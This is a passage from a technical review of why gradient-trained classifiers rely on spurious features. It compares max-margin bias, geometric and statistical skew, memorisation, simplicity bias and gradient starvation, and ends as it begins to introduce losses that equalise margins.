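According to the calculation, the max-margin solution for the main experiment, where $d = 300$, hardly relies on the spurious feature and would classify almost every test example correctly. The trained model did much worse. Puli and colleagues don't report computing the max-margin solution directly, though a standard solver could have done so, so a calculation is the best check available. On this evidence, the experiment doesn't support the claim they use it for.

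The simplest explanation is that training had not finished. Even at a final loss of around $10^{-9}$, the direction of the weights can still be far from its limit, because $\log t$ must first become large relative to the remainder $\rho(t)$.

Training may also have been converging to a different classifier. With a step size that satisfies the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, plain gradient descent would have a loss of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ after 50,000 steps on these data. The reported loss is far lower, so the run probably used larger steps, many small batches per epoch or an adaptive optimiser. Puli and colleagues report using AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, for their run with weight decay. An adaptive optimiser can converge to a different classifier from gradient descent, and that classifier may rely more on the spurious feature.

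The reported results jump between $d = 200$ and $d = 300$. The same calculation puts a threshold between these values, at about $d = 260$, above which the spurious feature and the noise can fit all 1,000 training examples without the stable feature. Below this threshold, the model has to use the stable feature to classify the training set correctly. Once $d$ is above it, the model can get the loss close to zero without the stable feature, and after that the gradients are so small that little changes.

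At $d = 800$, a very small weight decay penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, close to the calculated 51%. A small penalty should bring the weights closer to the max-margin solution, but AdamW doesn't apply weight decay as a simple penalty on the norm, so the close match may be partly luck. Larger penalties made test accuracy worse. Puli and colleagues explain this in line with their general argument that when the weights have to stay small, the model gets more margin per unit of weight from a feature that is ten times as large.

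### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues had already proposed a version of this argument that doesn't depend on a large spurious feature. They started from the noise-free data above, where the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature. They argued that real images, unlike these data, vary in difficulty, so fitting more of them takes larger weights.

They first checked this on MNIST digits, passed through a layer of random weights to make the two classes linearly separable. The norm of the max-margin classifier grew with the number of training images. They took this growth as given, but suspected it happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult images.

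Now add a spurious feature. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights that fit the whole training set without it, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that fit only the leftover group. Since the leftover group is much smaller, $w_{\min}$ has a much smaller norm. A classifier can therefore fit the shortcut group with the spurious feature and use something like $w_{\min}$ for the others, at a lower total cost than $w_{\text{all}}$. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. With $q = \lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and a spurious feature of size 1, they prove that the max-margin solution's weight on it satisfies

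$$1 - 2\sqrt{q} \ \leq\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \leq\ \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

If the leftover group needs only 1% of the norm, the spurious weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the feature changes a margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify a training example with a margin of 1. If the leftover group needs 95% of the norm, the spurious weight is at most about 0.05. The bounds are loose for intermediate values of $q$. At $q = 0.5$, they guarantee only that the weight is between $-0.41$ and 1.

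The noise in Puli and colleagues' data creates this kind of skew. With 20 leftover examples and $d = 800$, fitting only the leftover group requires a norm of about 0.16, while fitting everything without the spurious feature requires about 1. Even when $B$ is 1, the lower bound gives a spurious weight of at least 0.2, and the rough formula gives 0.48. So the max-margin solution uses the spurious feature even without a large $B$, though a large $B$ reduces the norm needed to use it.

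The bounds of Nagarajan and colleagues hold for any spurious feature that takes two values and is independent of the stable features within each class, but a positive weight on the spurious feature need not cause errors. Puli and colleagues raise this objection and cite their run at $d = 200$, where the model gave the spurious feature some weight and still reached 100% test accuracy. Their own theorem compares the two features directly and proves that accuracy in the leftover group is no better than chance, but only under conditions far harder to meet.

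### Overparameterisation and memorised exceptions

A 2020 study by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues linked reliance on spurious features to overparameterisation. As Behnia and colleagues summarise it, large models had poor worst-group accuracy when the groups differed greatly in size and the signal from the spurious features was about as strong as the signal from the stable ones. This happened even when training gave more weight to examples in the small group.

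Puli and colleagues object that in this study the spurious feature was informative even when the stable one was known, so the best predictor would use it anyway. That is a fair objection to using the study to explain Waterbirds, but a narrower concern about capacity remains. The linear calculation depends on whether the model can easily memorise the leftover group, which it can sometimes do even with fewer weights than examples.

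The failure of reweighting also supports the max-margin account. Giving leftover examples more weight in the loss multiplies their gradients by a constant, but gradients shrink exponentially as margins grow, so the constant eventually makes little difference. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows this with logistic regression on 100 points in the plane. Cutting the loss weight of half of one class to a tenth changed the path of training, but the model still approached the same max-margin solution. Training approached a different classifier when the outputs for those examples were instead shifted in proportion to the length of the model's weight vector.

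Behnia and colleagues prove a related result for data with many more dimensions than examples. They multiply the margins in each group by a different factor inside the loss, which makes gradient descent give the smaller group larger margins. With suitable factors, the worst-group error tends to zero as the model grows, however unequal the groups are, provided the stable signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. Adding a constant to each group's margin instead can leave a large error. The method requires knowing the spurious feature of every training example, and the proof requires $d$ to exceed roughly $n^2 \log n$. Still, we would expect both results if the max-margin solution is the problem, because only the changes that move that solution help.

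Bayat and colleagues put more emphasis on memorisation. They trained the same kind of linear classifier twice, on data with a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as strong as the stable one. Without noise specific to each example, the model learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the stable feature to fit the exceptions, and eventually did well on both the exceptions and the other examples. With the noise, it memorised the exceptions and never shifted to the stable feature.

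Their explanation is that memorising brings the training loss to zero, so training no longer pushes the classifier to learn the stable feature. This differs from the max-margin account, in which the final solution relies on the spurious feature because that makes the weights smaller, and further training won't help. If memorisation has only weakened the gradients, the classifier may still be moving towards the stable feature, but too slowly to notice. The calculation above suggests that Puli and colleagues saw something closer to this slow learning at $d = 300$, while the case with 20 leftover examples and $d = 800$ would be an example of the max-margin account.

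Bayat and colleagues also prove a theorem about their two cases, for very weak weight decay and a growing number of examples $n$. Without example-specific noise, the classifier uses only the stable feature. With noise, it predicts according to the spurious feature on nearly every new example, as long as $d$ is much larger than $\log n$ and the spurious feature is large enough. The requirement on $d$ seems too weak. The run at $d = 200$ had 1,000 examples, so $\log n$ was about 7, and its spurious feature was ten times as large as the stable one, yet it reached 100% test accuracy. A single run can't refute a theorem about a limit, but $d$ probably has to be large compared with the size of the leftover group, not just with $\log n$.

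They found signs of the same behaviour in a neural network trained on Waterbirds. To measure memorisation, they estimated how much the network's confidence in the correct label of a training image would fall if that image were removed from the training set. The estimated drop was larger for birds on the unusual background, as one would expect if the network recognised those images individually. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' earlier finding that networks could correctly classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still do badly on new ones.

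The measurement doesn't show whether memorisation caused the spurious reliance or followed from it, because a network that relies on the background can fit the exceptions only by memorising them. Better evidence comes from a training method that Bayat and colleagues designed to discourage memorisation. It shifts the network's outputs during training, using predictions from a second model that had not trained on the same example. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA, and the estimated memorisation fell. The CelebA baseline is weak, though, since Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with default ERM and better tuning. The method also gives more weight to examples that the second model gets wrong, which could help for reasons other than reduced memorisation.

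### Losses with a different tail

If the exponential tail of log-loss causes the problem, a loss with a heavier tail might avoid it. Puli and colleagues mention losses that fall as a power of the margin, such as $1/(1 + \text{margin}^K)$. Gradient descent on these losses doesn't approach the max-margin solution, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply, and Puli and colleagues leave open whether such losses would avoid the problem.

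There is reason to expect the same fault in other decreasing losses. Ji and colleagues showed in 2020 that gradient descent on such losses generally follows the classifiers with the lowest loss for each size of the weights. If the spurious feature provides more margin for the same weight, using it can lower the loss, whatever the shape of the loss function's tail.

The rough formula can be adapted to check this by minimising the average loss while keeping the norm of the weights fixed. With 100 leftover examples out of 1,000, $d = 300$ and $B = 10$, the spurious share is about 0.61 for a loss that falls as 1 divided by the margin, and about 0.57 for one that falls as 1 divided by the square of the margin. The max-margin solution gives 0.43 under the same approximation.

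A heavier tail makes the reliance worse here. The max-margin solution depends only on the smallest margins, so it has to do equally well on the leftover group and the shortcut group. A heavy-tailed loss keeps rewarding larger margins on every example, and 90% of the examples are in the shortcut group. In the calculation for the first loss, leftover margins settle at about a third the size of the shortcut group's margins. This estimate ignores random fluctuations, which mattered a great deal at $d = 300$, so the exact shares aren't reliable. But it doesn't support the idea that log-loss is unusually bad among losses that always reward a larger margin.

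### From linear models to neural networks

Puli and colleagues repeated their experiment with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. They used 3,000 training examples and reduced $d$ to 100. The result looked much the same. After 40,000 epochs the network classified the training set perfectly, with a loss below $10^{-10}$, but its test accuracy was under 40%.

A linear model should not behave this way on these data. The leftover group has about 300 examples, three times the number of input coordinates, and the rough formula gives a spurious share of only 0.08. But the network has about 20,000 weights and can memorise far more than a linear model with the same 100 inputs. For a neural network, the $d$ in the linear argument must therefore stand for something like the capacity to memorise, and nobody has a simple formula for that.

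Nagarajan and colleagues looked for geometric skew in larger networks. They added a line to the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and made the line's colour correlate with the class only during training. A ResNet, a common type of image network, lost at least 10 points of accuracy on images without that correlation. They attribute the fall to the larger weights that a ResNet needs to fit more of the dataset.

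In another experiment, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When every test image was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Their explanation is that the tint creates a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. The argument about norms can explain both results, but neither experiment measures whether the network has approached a solution with the smallest possible weights.

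The theory is also weaker for networks. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear models and, under restrictive assumptions, the training of a single layer in a deep network. In practice, engineers stop training after a limited number of epochs. Puli and colleagues trained on CelebA for 20 epochs and kept the model from the epoch with the best validation result. For default ERM, that was epoch 13, when the training loss was about 0.4. At such a high loss, many margins are still small, and the exponential tail has had little time to concentrate the gradient on the support vectors. Whatever made the weaker CelebA runs rely on gender must therefore have acted early in training.

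## Why the spurious feature is learned first and may stay

Several theories describe training long before gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution. They give largely the same reason why a network learns a spurious feature first, but different reasons why it would still rely on that feature later, even though a perfect stable feature was available throughout.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple or strong features first, and sometimes only those. Researchers use "simple" in several senses. It can mean that a feature is linear while the competing feature is not, that it is larger or less noisy, or that a network learns it in fewer steps.

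Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed the order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with SGD. Every few epochs, they recorded the network's average output on landbirds with a land background, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background-alone outputs levelled off much sooner than the bird-alone outputs.

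They also give a condition under which this should happen. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in the shortcut group, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious and stable features. The condition is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ measures how well the spurious feature tracks the label. In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the background has to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. With $\alpha = 0.6$ it would have to be five times as strong, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ no strength would be enough.

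When the condition holds, Fazla and Hashemi prove that the expected margin is positive in the shortcut group and negative in the leftover group for an initial period of unspecified length. The proof covers very wide networks whose output stays approximately linear in the weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). The theorem doesn't establish their further claim that the influence of the spurious feature will be evident throughout training.

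Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, reach nearly the same condition by another route. In their model, each input is the sum of a stable vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and noise. They analyse a two-layer network trained with squared error, using an earlier result that such a network at first behaves like a linear model. With two equally common classes, the contributions of the two features to the output then grow in the ratio

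$$\frac{\text{spurious contribution}}{\text{stable contribution}} \approx (2\alpha - 1)\,\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}$$

If strength means squared length, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when Fazla and Hashemi's condition holds. For the linear data of Puli and colleagues, it gives the head start of 80 to 1.

The spurious feature pushes the network's outputs for the two groups in opposite directions, so the outputs separate the groups early in training. Yang and colleagues prove this for nearly all training examples. They also demonstrate it on a version of Coloured MNIST, where colour almost completely determined a small image network's output up to the second epoch. Their method for reducing reliance on spurious features, SPARE, clusters the outputs at this stage, then samples the smaller clusters more often.

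A second theorem covers a slightly later stage, after about $d \log d$ steps divided by the step size, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the relative noise of the spurious and stable features, meaning each feature's noise divided by its size. In the shortcut group, the stable feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to an output that should be 1 or $-1$. If the spurious feature has a tenth of the stable feature's relative noise, this limit is about 0.14. This makes sense because a linear model gives more weight to the less noisy of two similar measurements of the label. But the theorem holds only if the leftover group becomes a vanishing share of the data as the dataset grows, and it doesn't cover later training.

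LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a stable feature that a linear model cannot use. Every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so it is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. Neither coordinate alone predicts the label. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability $\alpha$, and the others are noise. They train a two-layer network on log-loss using SGD, with fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them.

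At first the weights on both features grow exponentially, but the spurious weights get ahead because the part of their growth that doesn't depend on their current size is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, or 100 times with 10,000 coordinates. The spurious feature soon determines almost every prediction. Margins in the shortcut group then become large, which slows the growth of the spurious weights and suppresses the growth of the stable ones. By the time the network would have learned XOR if there were no spurious feature, its accuracy tends to 100% in the shortcut group and 0% in the leftover group as $d$ grows.

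This theorem applies only when the leftover share shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so it does not cover a fixed share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with fixed shares and 100 coordinates. When the leftover group was large enough, several hidden units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network could eventually classify both groups perfectly, though other hidden units still represented the spurious feature.

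They also give a formula for when the stable feature overtakes the spurious one in an idealised network with a single unit. While the stable weight is small, it grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If the stable weight is 0.01 when the spurious weight has settled, it takes about 13 units of time (steps multiplied by step size) to overtake the spurious weight with a leftover share of 10%. It takes 59 units with a share of 1%, and 404 with a share of 0.1%. So in this model, the stable feature takes longer to overtake the spurious one when the leftover group is rarer, but it always does eventually.

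The spurious feature isn't always learned first. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on features called staircase functions, in which each term builds on the previous one and is easier to learn once the network has learned the ones before it. The spurious and stable features were both staircases, but the spurious one was shorter. The networks learned both at the same time, starting with the first terms of each.

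This caused problems for SPARE, Just Train Twice and similar methods, which use an early model to find the leftover group. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and inferred leftover groups by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in either. The overlap never rose above 0.5 for any method on the staircase data, but it came close to 1 when the spurious feature was much easier.

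Puli and colleagues object more broadly that simplicity bias describes early training but doesn't explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive stable feature later. They add that both features in their linear data are linear, so a preference for linear features can't explain why the network favors one over the other. This second objection depends on how simplicity is defined, since under Yang and colleagues' definition a feature ten times as large would count as simpler. The first is harder to answer, because none of these theorems proves that a network with a fixed share of leftover examples will keep relying on the spurious feature, and the simulations suggest that it often won't.

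### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation may be one reason the classifier learns the stable feature late. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) extended it to features that differ in strength.

The gradient of log-loss falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.018 at a margin of 4, whichever feature produced the margin. If the spurious feature alone gives every example a margin of 4, the stable feature receives a signal about 28 times weaker than at the start, even though the network has learned nothing about it yet.

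Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate separated the classes by a narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer didn't change this, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, a different architecture or the Adam optimiser.

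However, the horizontal coordinate in this example classifies every training point correctly. Most spurious features don't, and the leftover group then continues to push. Suppose a model has learned only the spurious feature. Log-loss is lowest when that feature contributes a margin of $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ in the shortcut group and minus that amount in the leftover group. The push per example is then $1-\alpha$ in the shortcut group and $\alpha$ in the leftover group, so the average push towards the stable feature is

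$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

It was $\tfrac12$ at the start, so the spurious feature has reduced it to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times that value. Qiu and colleagues derive this factor for a network in which one part has fully learned the spurious feature and the rest still outputs values near zero.

| Share of examples in the shortcut group | Push towards the stable feature, relative to the start |
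|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

The factor is nearly flat for weak correlations and falls quickly for strong ones. This fits Qiu and colleagues' measurements of how many epochs a network needed to reach 97.5% accuracy on the stable feature. The number of epochs hardly changed until the correlation passed a threshold, and then it rose steeply. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the stable feature more, presumably because the network learned them sooner and so spent more of its training with a weaker push toward the stable feature. Even spurious features almost as complex as the stable one caused a noticeable delay.

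Squared error also causes this kind of starvation. When it is applied to the raw output, a model that uses only the spurious feature gives it a weight of $2\alpha - 1$. The average push towards the stable feature then falls to $1 - (2\alpha-1)^2 = 4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of its starting value, the same fraction as with log-loss.

At $\alpha = 0.9$, a spurious feature leaves the stable one with about a third of its original signal, half of which comes from the leftover group. This slows learning of the stable feature but doesn't stop it. If the model memorises the leftover examples so that they too have margins of 4, the push towards the stable feature drops from 0.18 to 0.018, and it continues to shrink as the margins grow. Bayat and colleagues found that models which could memorise the exceptions never shifted to the stable feature. Starvation has a lasting effect here only if the model also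 memorises the leftover examples or the spurious feature is perfect.

The formal theory of Pezeshki and colleagues is narrower than this account. They too work in the neural tangent kernel regime. They split the network's response to the training data into independent directions, which they call features, and measure the strength $s_j$ of each. Let $z_j^*$ be the response to feature $j$ at the minimum of log-loss with weight decay. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

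$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two features when feature 1 is the stronger and the two are weakly coupled. Although they describe starvation as something that happens during learning, the theorem compares the end points of regularised training. It is closer to the max-margin argument than it first appears, because with very weak weight decay the end point has nearly the max-margin direction.

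Puli and colleagues object that the proof's main assumption fails in their linear data. The supporting lemma assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to a single training example, so different examples must be nearly orthogonal. In the linear data, two examples with the same label and the same spurious feature have an inner product of $10^2 + 1 = 101$, plus random noise, but the lemma requires a value far below 1.

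The objection is correct, and it probably applies to most image datasets too, since hundreds of Waterbirds photographs share a water background. It means the theorem can't explain the linear experiment, but the simpler observation that log-loss gradients shrink once examples have large margins still holds for any model. Pezeshki and colleagues also used their theory to derive a penalty on the network's outputs, called spectral decoupling. The penalty works on the linear data, which the theory doesn't cover, so its success is not evidence for the theory.

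### Statistical skew

A model can classify every example correctly and still give the spurious feature some weight. To study how long that weight lasts, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear model by gradient descent on the noise-free data, with both features taking the values $+1$ and $-1$. Although the max-margin solution on this data ignores the spurious feature, the feature's share of the weights seemed to stall, at a higher level when the spurious correlation was stronger. They call this failure statistical skew because it depends on how many examples each group has, not on where those examples lie.

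The reason is visible in the equations for the two weights. Let $a$ be the weight on the stable feature and $b$ the weight on the spurious one. The margin is $a + b$ in the shortcut group and $a - b$ in the leftover group. Following Nagarajan and colleagues, take the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves like log-loss at large margins, and very small steps. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \alpha e^{-(a+b)} + (1-\alpha)e^{-(a-b)}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \alpha e^{-(a+b)} - (1-\alpha)e^{-(a-b)}$$

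The spurious weight initially grows at the rate $2\alpha - 1$. It stops growing when the two terms in the second equation cancel, at $b = \tfrac12\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is 1.10 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Under gradient descent, it then stays at this value indefinitely. The stable weight keeps growing, but only like $\log t$, so the ratio of the spurious weight to the stable one falls like $1/\log t$.

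Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for any data in which the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, provided that the stable features are perfect and a few other simplifying conditions hold. The ratio of the two contributions is at most of order

$$\frac{\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}{\log t}$$

and they give a lower bound that also shrinks like $1/\log t$ and grows with the correlation. With no correlation, both bounds are zero.

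The next table shows how slow this is for $\alpha = 0.9$. Its values come from solving the equations above for the exponential loss, and the corresponding ones for squared error on the raw output, starting from zero weights. Time again means steps multiplied by step size.

| Spurious weight relative to the stable one | Time with exponential loss | Time with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 400 | 2.7 |
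| 10% | about 98,000 | 4.3 |
| 5% | about 5.8 billion | 5.9 |

Squared error shrinks the spurious weight exponentially fast, because a margin above 1 in the shortcut group pushes the weight back down. Exponential loss and log-loss have no such correction. The choice among these losses greatly affects statistical skew, but it has little effect on gradient starvation or on which features are learned first.

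Qiu and colleagues use a similar calculation for log-loss to explain why networks retain spurious features. They fix the margin from the stable feature and find the best margin for the spurious feature to add. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the best value is 2.20 when the stable feature provides no margin. As the stable margin grows without limit, their formula gives a best value that approaches 1.10, the same value as above, and not zero as they write. This correction strengthens their point, since removing the spurious feature completely never minimises log-loss, however well the model has learned the stable one.

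Still, this kind of reliance is fairly mild. On the four-point data, the stable weight is always larger than the spurious one, so the model classifies the leftover group correctly from the first step. Errors appear only if the spurious feature is larger at test time than in training, for example because the colours are more vivid. If the spurious feature is ten times as large as the stable one, the leftover group does start out misclassified, but with log-loss and no noise, the stable feature overtakes the spurious one after about 10 units of time. Statistical skew alone therefore can't produce the below-chance accuracy that Puli and colleagues saw after 50,000 epochs.

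To separate statistical skew from geometric skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one where the feature contradicted it. They trained one network on the two copies combined, which formed a balanced set. For a second network, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicating an image adds no new point for the classifier to fit, so the max-margin solution is the same for both training sets.

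The second network nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature. This was true of a fully connected network on MNIST digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, tested on images that differed from the training images in both the size of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label. The max-margin argument predicts no difference between the two training sets, so the cause must act during training. The experiment can't show whether the cause is the slow fading of the spurious weight or the starvation of the stable feature, because duplication strengthens both.

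It also qualifies the earlier finding that giving leftover examples more weight doesn't change the max-margin solution. Reweighting affects the average loss in the same way as duplicating those examples, so it may well help in a run that stops long before reaching that solution.

### The favoured group can change

A classifier may perform better on one group early in training and on another later if different mechanisms dominate at different times. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an exactly solvable model. A linear classifier trains with squared error on fresh examples from two clusters, each example having a very large number of input coordinates. The label follows a fixed linear rule, which acts as the stable feature. The direction between the clusters is the spurious feature, because one cluster contains mostly positive examples and the other mostly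 negative ones.

The classifier learns these two directions at different speeds. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $v$ the squared size of the shift between clusters and $\Delta$ the variance within them. The typical learning times are

$$\tau_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1}{\eta(v + \Delta)}, \qquad \tau_{\text{stable}} = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}$$

in units of examples seen per input coordinate. In their example $\eta = 0.5$, $v = 16$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, and the spurious feature alone classifies 90% of examples correctly. The times come to 0.12 and 20. With 1,000 coordinates, the classifier needs about 120 examples to find the spurious direction and about 20,000 to find the stable one. It first aligns almost perfectly with the spurious direction, then leaves it and aligns almost perfectly with the true rule.

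A larger step size shortens both times by the same factor. The classifier would go through the same sequence in fewer steps and rely on the spurious feature for the same fraction of training. So in this model, faster learning alone doesn't increase reliance on the spurious feature; a procedure would have to change the ratio of the two times to do that.

The order is more complicated when the clusters differ in size and variance and follow slightly different rules. In one example, the first cluster has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the second has 25% and a variance of 0.5. The classifier does better on the first cluster at the start because the spurious direction suits it, then better on the second because that cluster's higher variance produces larger gradients. In the end it favours the first again, because the final preference depends on each cluster's share of the data multiplied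 by its standard deviation. This product is 0.24 for the first cluster and 0.18 for the second.

Jain and colleagues reproduced both single and double changes of preference in a two-layer network trained to detect rotated MNIST digits, averaging over 100 runs. They also found a single change on CIFAR-10, where the network at first did better on a group of brighter images and later on a larger group of darker ones. The MNIST experiments also used squared error, but similar changes appeared on CelebA with other losses. Someone who compares two training procedures after the same number of epochs could therefore catch them in different phases and mistake a difference in progress for a difference in the final solution.

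### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms lead to different predictions, but "a stronger spurious feature" can mean a larger feature or a more highly correlated one, and we have to consider the two separately. The last row covers the max-margin preference.

| Mechanism | Longer training | Larger spurious feature | Higher correlation | Different loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | No firm prediction after the early period | Larger head start | Larger head start | Same order for any loss that depends on the margin |
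| Gradient starvation | Stable feature catches up slowly, unless the model has memorised the leftover group | Starts sooner, but the slowdown is the same | Greater slowdown | Same initial slowdown with squared error |
| Statistical skew | Relative reliance fades like $1/\log t$ | Little effect late in training | Slower fading | Fades quickly with squared error |
| Max-margin preference | Reliance remains | More reliance | More reliance, as fewer examples need memorising | Should disappear if the loss equalises margins |

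Longer training separates these mechanisms best, and the results depend strongly on whether the examples are fresh. LaBonte and Muthukumar, Qiu and colleagues, and Jain and colleagues all used fresh examples in their main simulations. Their models learned the spurious feature early and the stable feature later, as long as the leftover group was a reasonable share of the data. Puli and colleagues reused the same 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs, and their model remained below chance. Qiu and colleagues also found that slower learning of the stable feature led to worse performance when the dataset was small, which links the two settings.

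Memorisation explains this pattern well. With fresh examples, the model keeps misclassifying the leftover group until it learns the stable feature, so the group keeps producing a strong gradient. With a small fixed dataset, the model can memorise the leftover group before it learns the stable feature, and the gradient then almost vanishes. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same task with and without fresh examples and track the weight on each feature.

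Starvation after memorisation also fits the linear experiment with 300 input coordinates better than the other mechanisms. The max-margin solution would hardly rely on the spurious feature there, and under statistical skew without noise, the stable feature would overtake the spurious one early. Simplicity bias explains only why the spurious feature is learned first, which also happens with margin control but doesn't lead to the same failure.

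Whether faster training increases reliance on the spurious feature depends mostly on the relative speed of three processes: learning the spurious feature, learning the stable feature and memorising the leftover examples. An optimiser that speeds up all three equally reaches the same outcome sooner. One that speeds up learning the stable feature most could reduce reliance on the spurious feature, because fewer leftover examples would remain to memorise. One that mainly speeds up memorisation could increase that reliance even while training loss falls quickly.

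## Losses that equalise margins

If classifiers rely on a spurious feature because gradient descent is biased towards large margins, a loss that doesn't reward large margins should help. Puli and colleagues propose losses that push every margin towards the same value. A classifier that uses only a perfect stable feature can give every example the same margin, but one that also uses the spurious feature gives larger margins to the shortcut group than to the leftover group, unless it makes up the difference by memorising.

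### Why equal margins rule out the spurious feature

Their Theorem 2 concerns the linear data with inputs $x = [Bz,\ y,\ \delta]$. Suppose there are fewer input coordinates than training examples, $d < n$, and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin $b$. Then, with probability 1, its weights are $[0,\ b,\ 0, \dots, 0]$, so it uses only the stable feature.

To see why, write out the margin of example $i$:

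$$w_y + w_z B\,y_i z_i + w_\delta \cdot (y_i \delta_i) = b$$

Setting $w_y = b$ and every other weight to zero solves this equation for all examples. If there were a second solution, the difference $u$ between the two would satisfy

$$u_y + u_z B\,y_i z_i + u_\delta \cdot (y_i \delta_i) = 0$$

for all $n$ examples, which gives more equations than unknowns. The product $y_i z_i$ is $+1$ in the shortcut group and $-1$ in the leftover group, so the first two terms can't cancel in both groups. Random noise vectors will almost surely not make up the difference on every example, so $u$ must be zero. The argument needs at least one leftover example, since otherwise nothing in the training set distinguishes the two features.

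The max-margin solution only has to give each example a margin of at least 1, which allows memorisation that requiring a margin of exactly 1 rules out.

The theorem no longer holds when there are more coordinates than examples. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) proves a closely related result for linear data without a spurious feature. A classifier trained with a convex penalty on its outputs is perfect on new data if and only if $d < n$. With more coordinates, the classifier can have extra weights that leave the training margins equal but change its outputs on new examples.

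A spurious feature makes this failure worse. We can calculate the effect for 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the leftover group, with $B = 10$. When a convex loss has a single best margin, gradient descent from zero weights approaches the uniform-margin solution with the smallest norm. If the two features leave example $i$ short of the target by $a_i$, the noise weights must supply exactly $a_i$, which requires a squared length of about $\sum a_i^2/(d-n)$. Minimising the total squared norm gives the values in the uniform-margin columns below. The shortcut group again makes up 10% of the test data.

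| $d$ | Spurious share, max-margin | Test accuracy, max-margin | Spurious share, uniform-margin | Test accuracy, uniform-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.52 | 51% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,100 | 0.63 | 35% | 0.18 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 19% | 0.68 | 31% |

Equalising the margins still helps a great deal with 1,100 coordinates, but with 2,000 both classifiers are well below chance, because the model can equalise the margins by memorising the training examples.

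This also explains an apparent contradiction with *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which argues that a robust classifier should give the leftover group much larger margins than the shortcut group. In this account, ERM fails because maximising the smallest margin makes the two groups' training margins equal. The paper's loss shifts each margin by an amount that depends on how rare the example's combination of label and spurious feature is. With two balanced classes and 95% of examples in the shortcut group, it raises shortcut margins and lowers leftover margins by $\log 19 \approx 2.9$, so a leftover example needs a margin 5.9 larger to have the same loss. Larger margins for the leftover group make sense if memorisation supplies part of them, since that part won't carry over to new examples, but equal margins are enough if the model can't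 memorise.

Neural networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover them. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many uniform-margin solutions then exist and that something else, such as weight decay, has to determine which one training finds. Their small network also had more weights than examples, yet it reached 100% test accuracy with margin control. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how easily a network memorises, and this task had only 100 input coordinates.

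### Four margin-control losses

Each margin-control loss falls as the margin grows up to some threshold and rises beyond it. Write $m$ for the margin and $\ell$ for log-loss. The size of the model's output equals the size of the margin, so $f^2 = m^2$. The four losses are:

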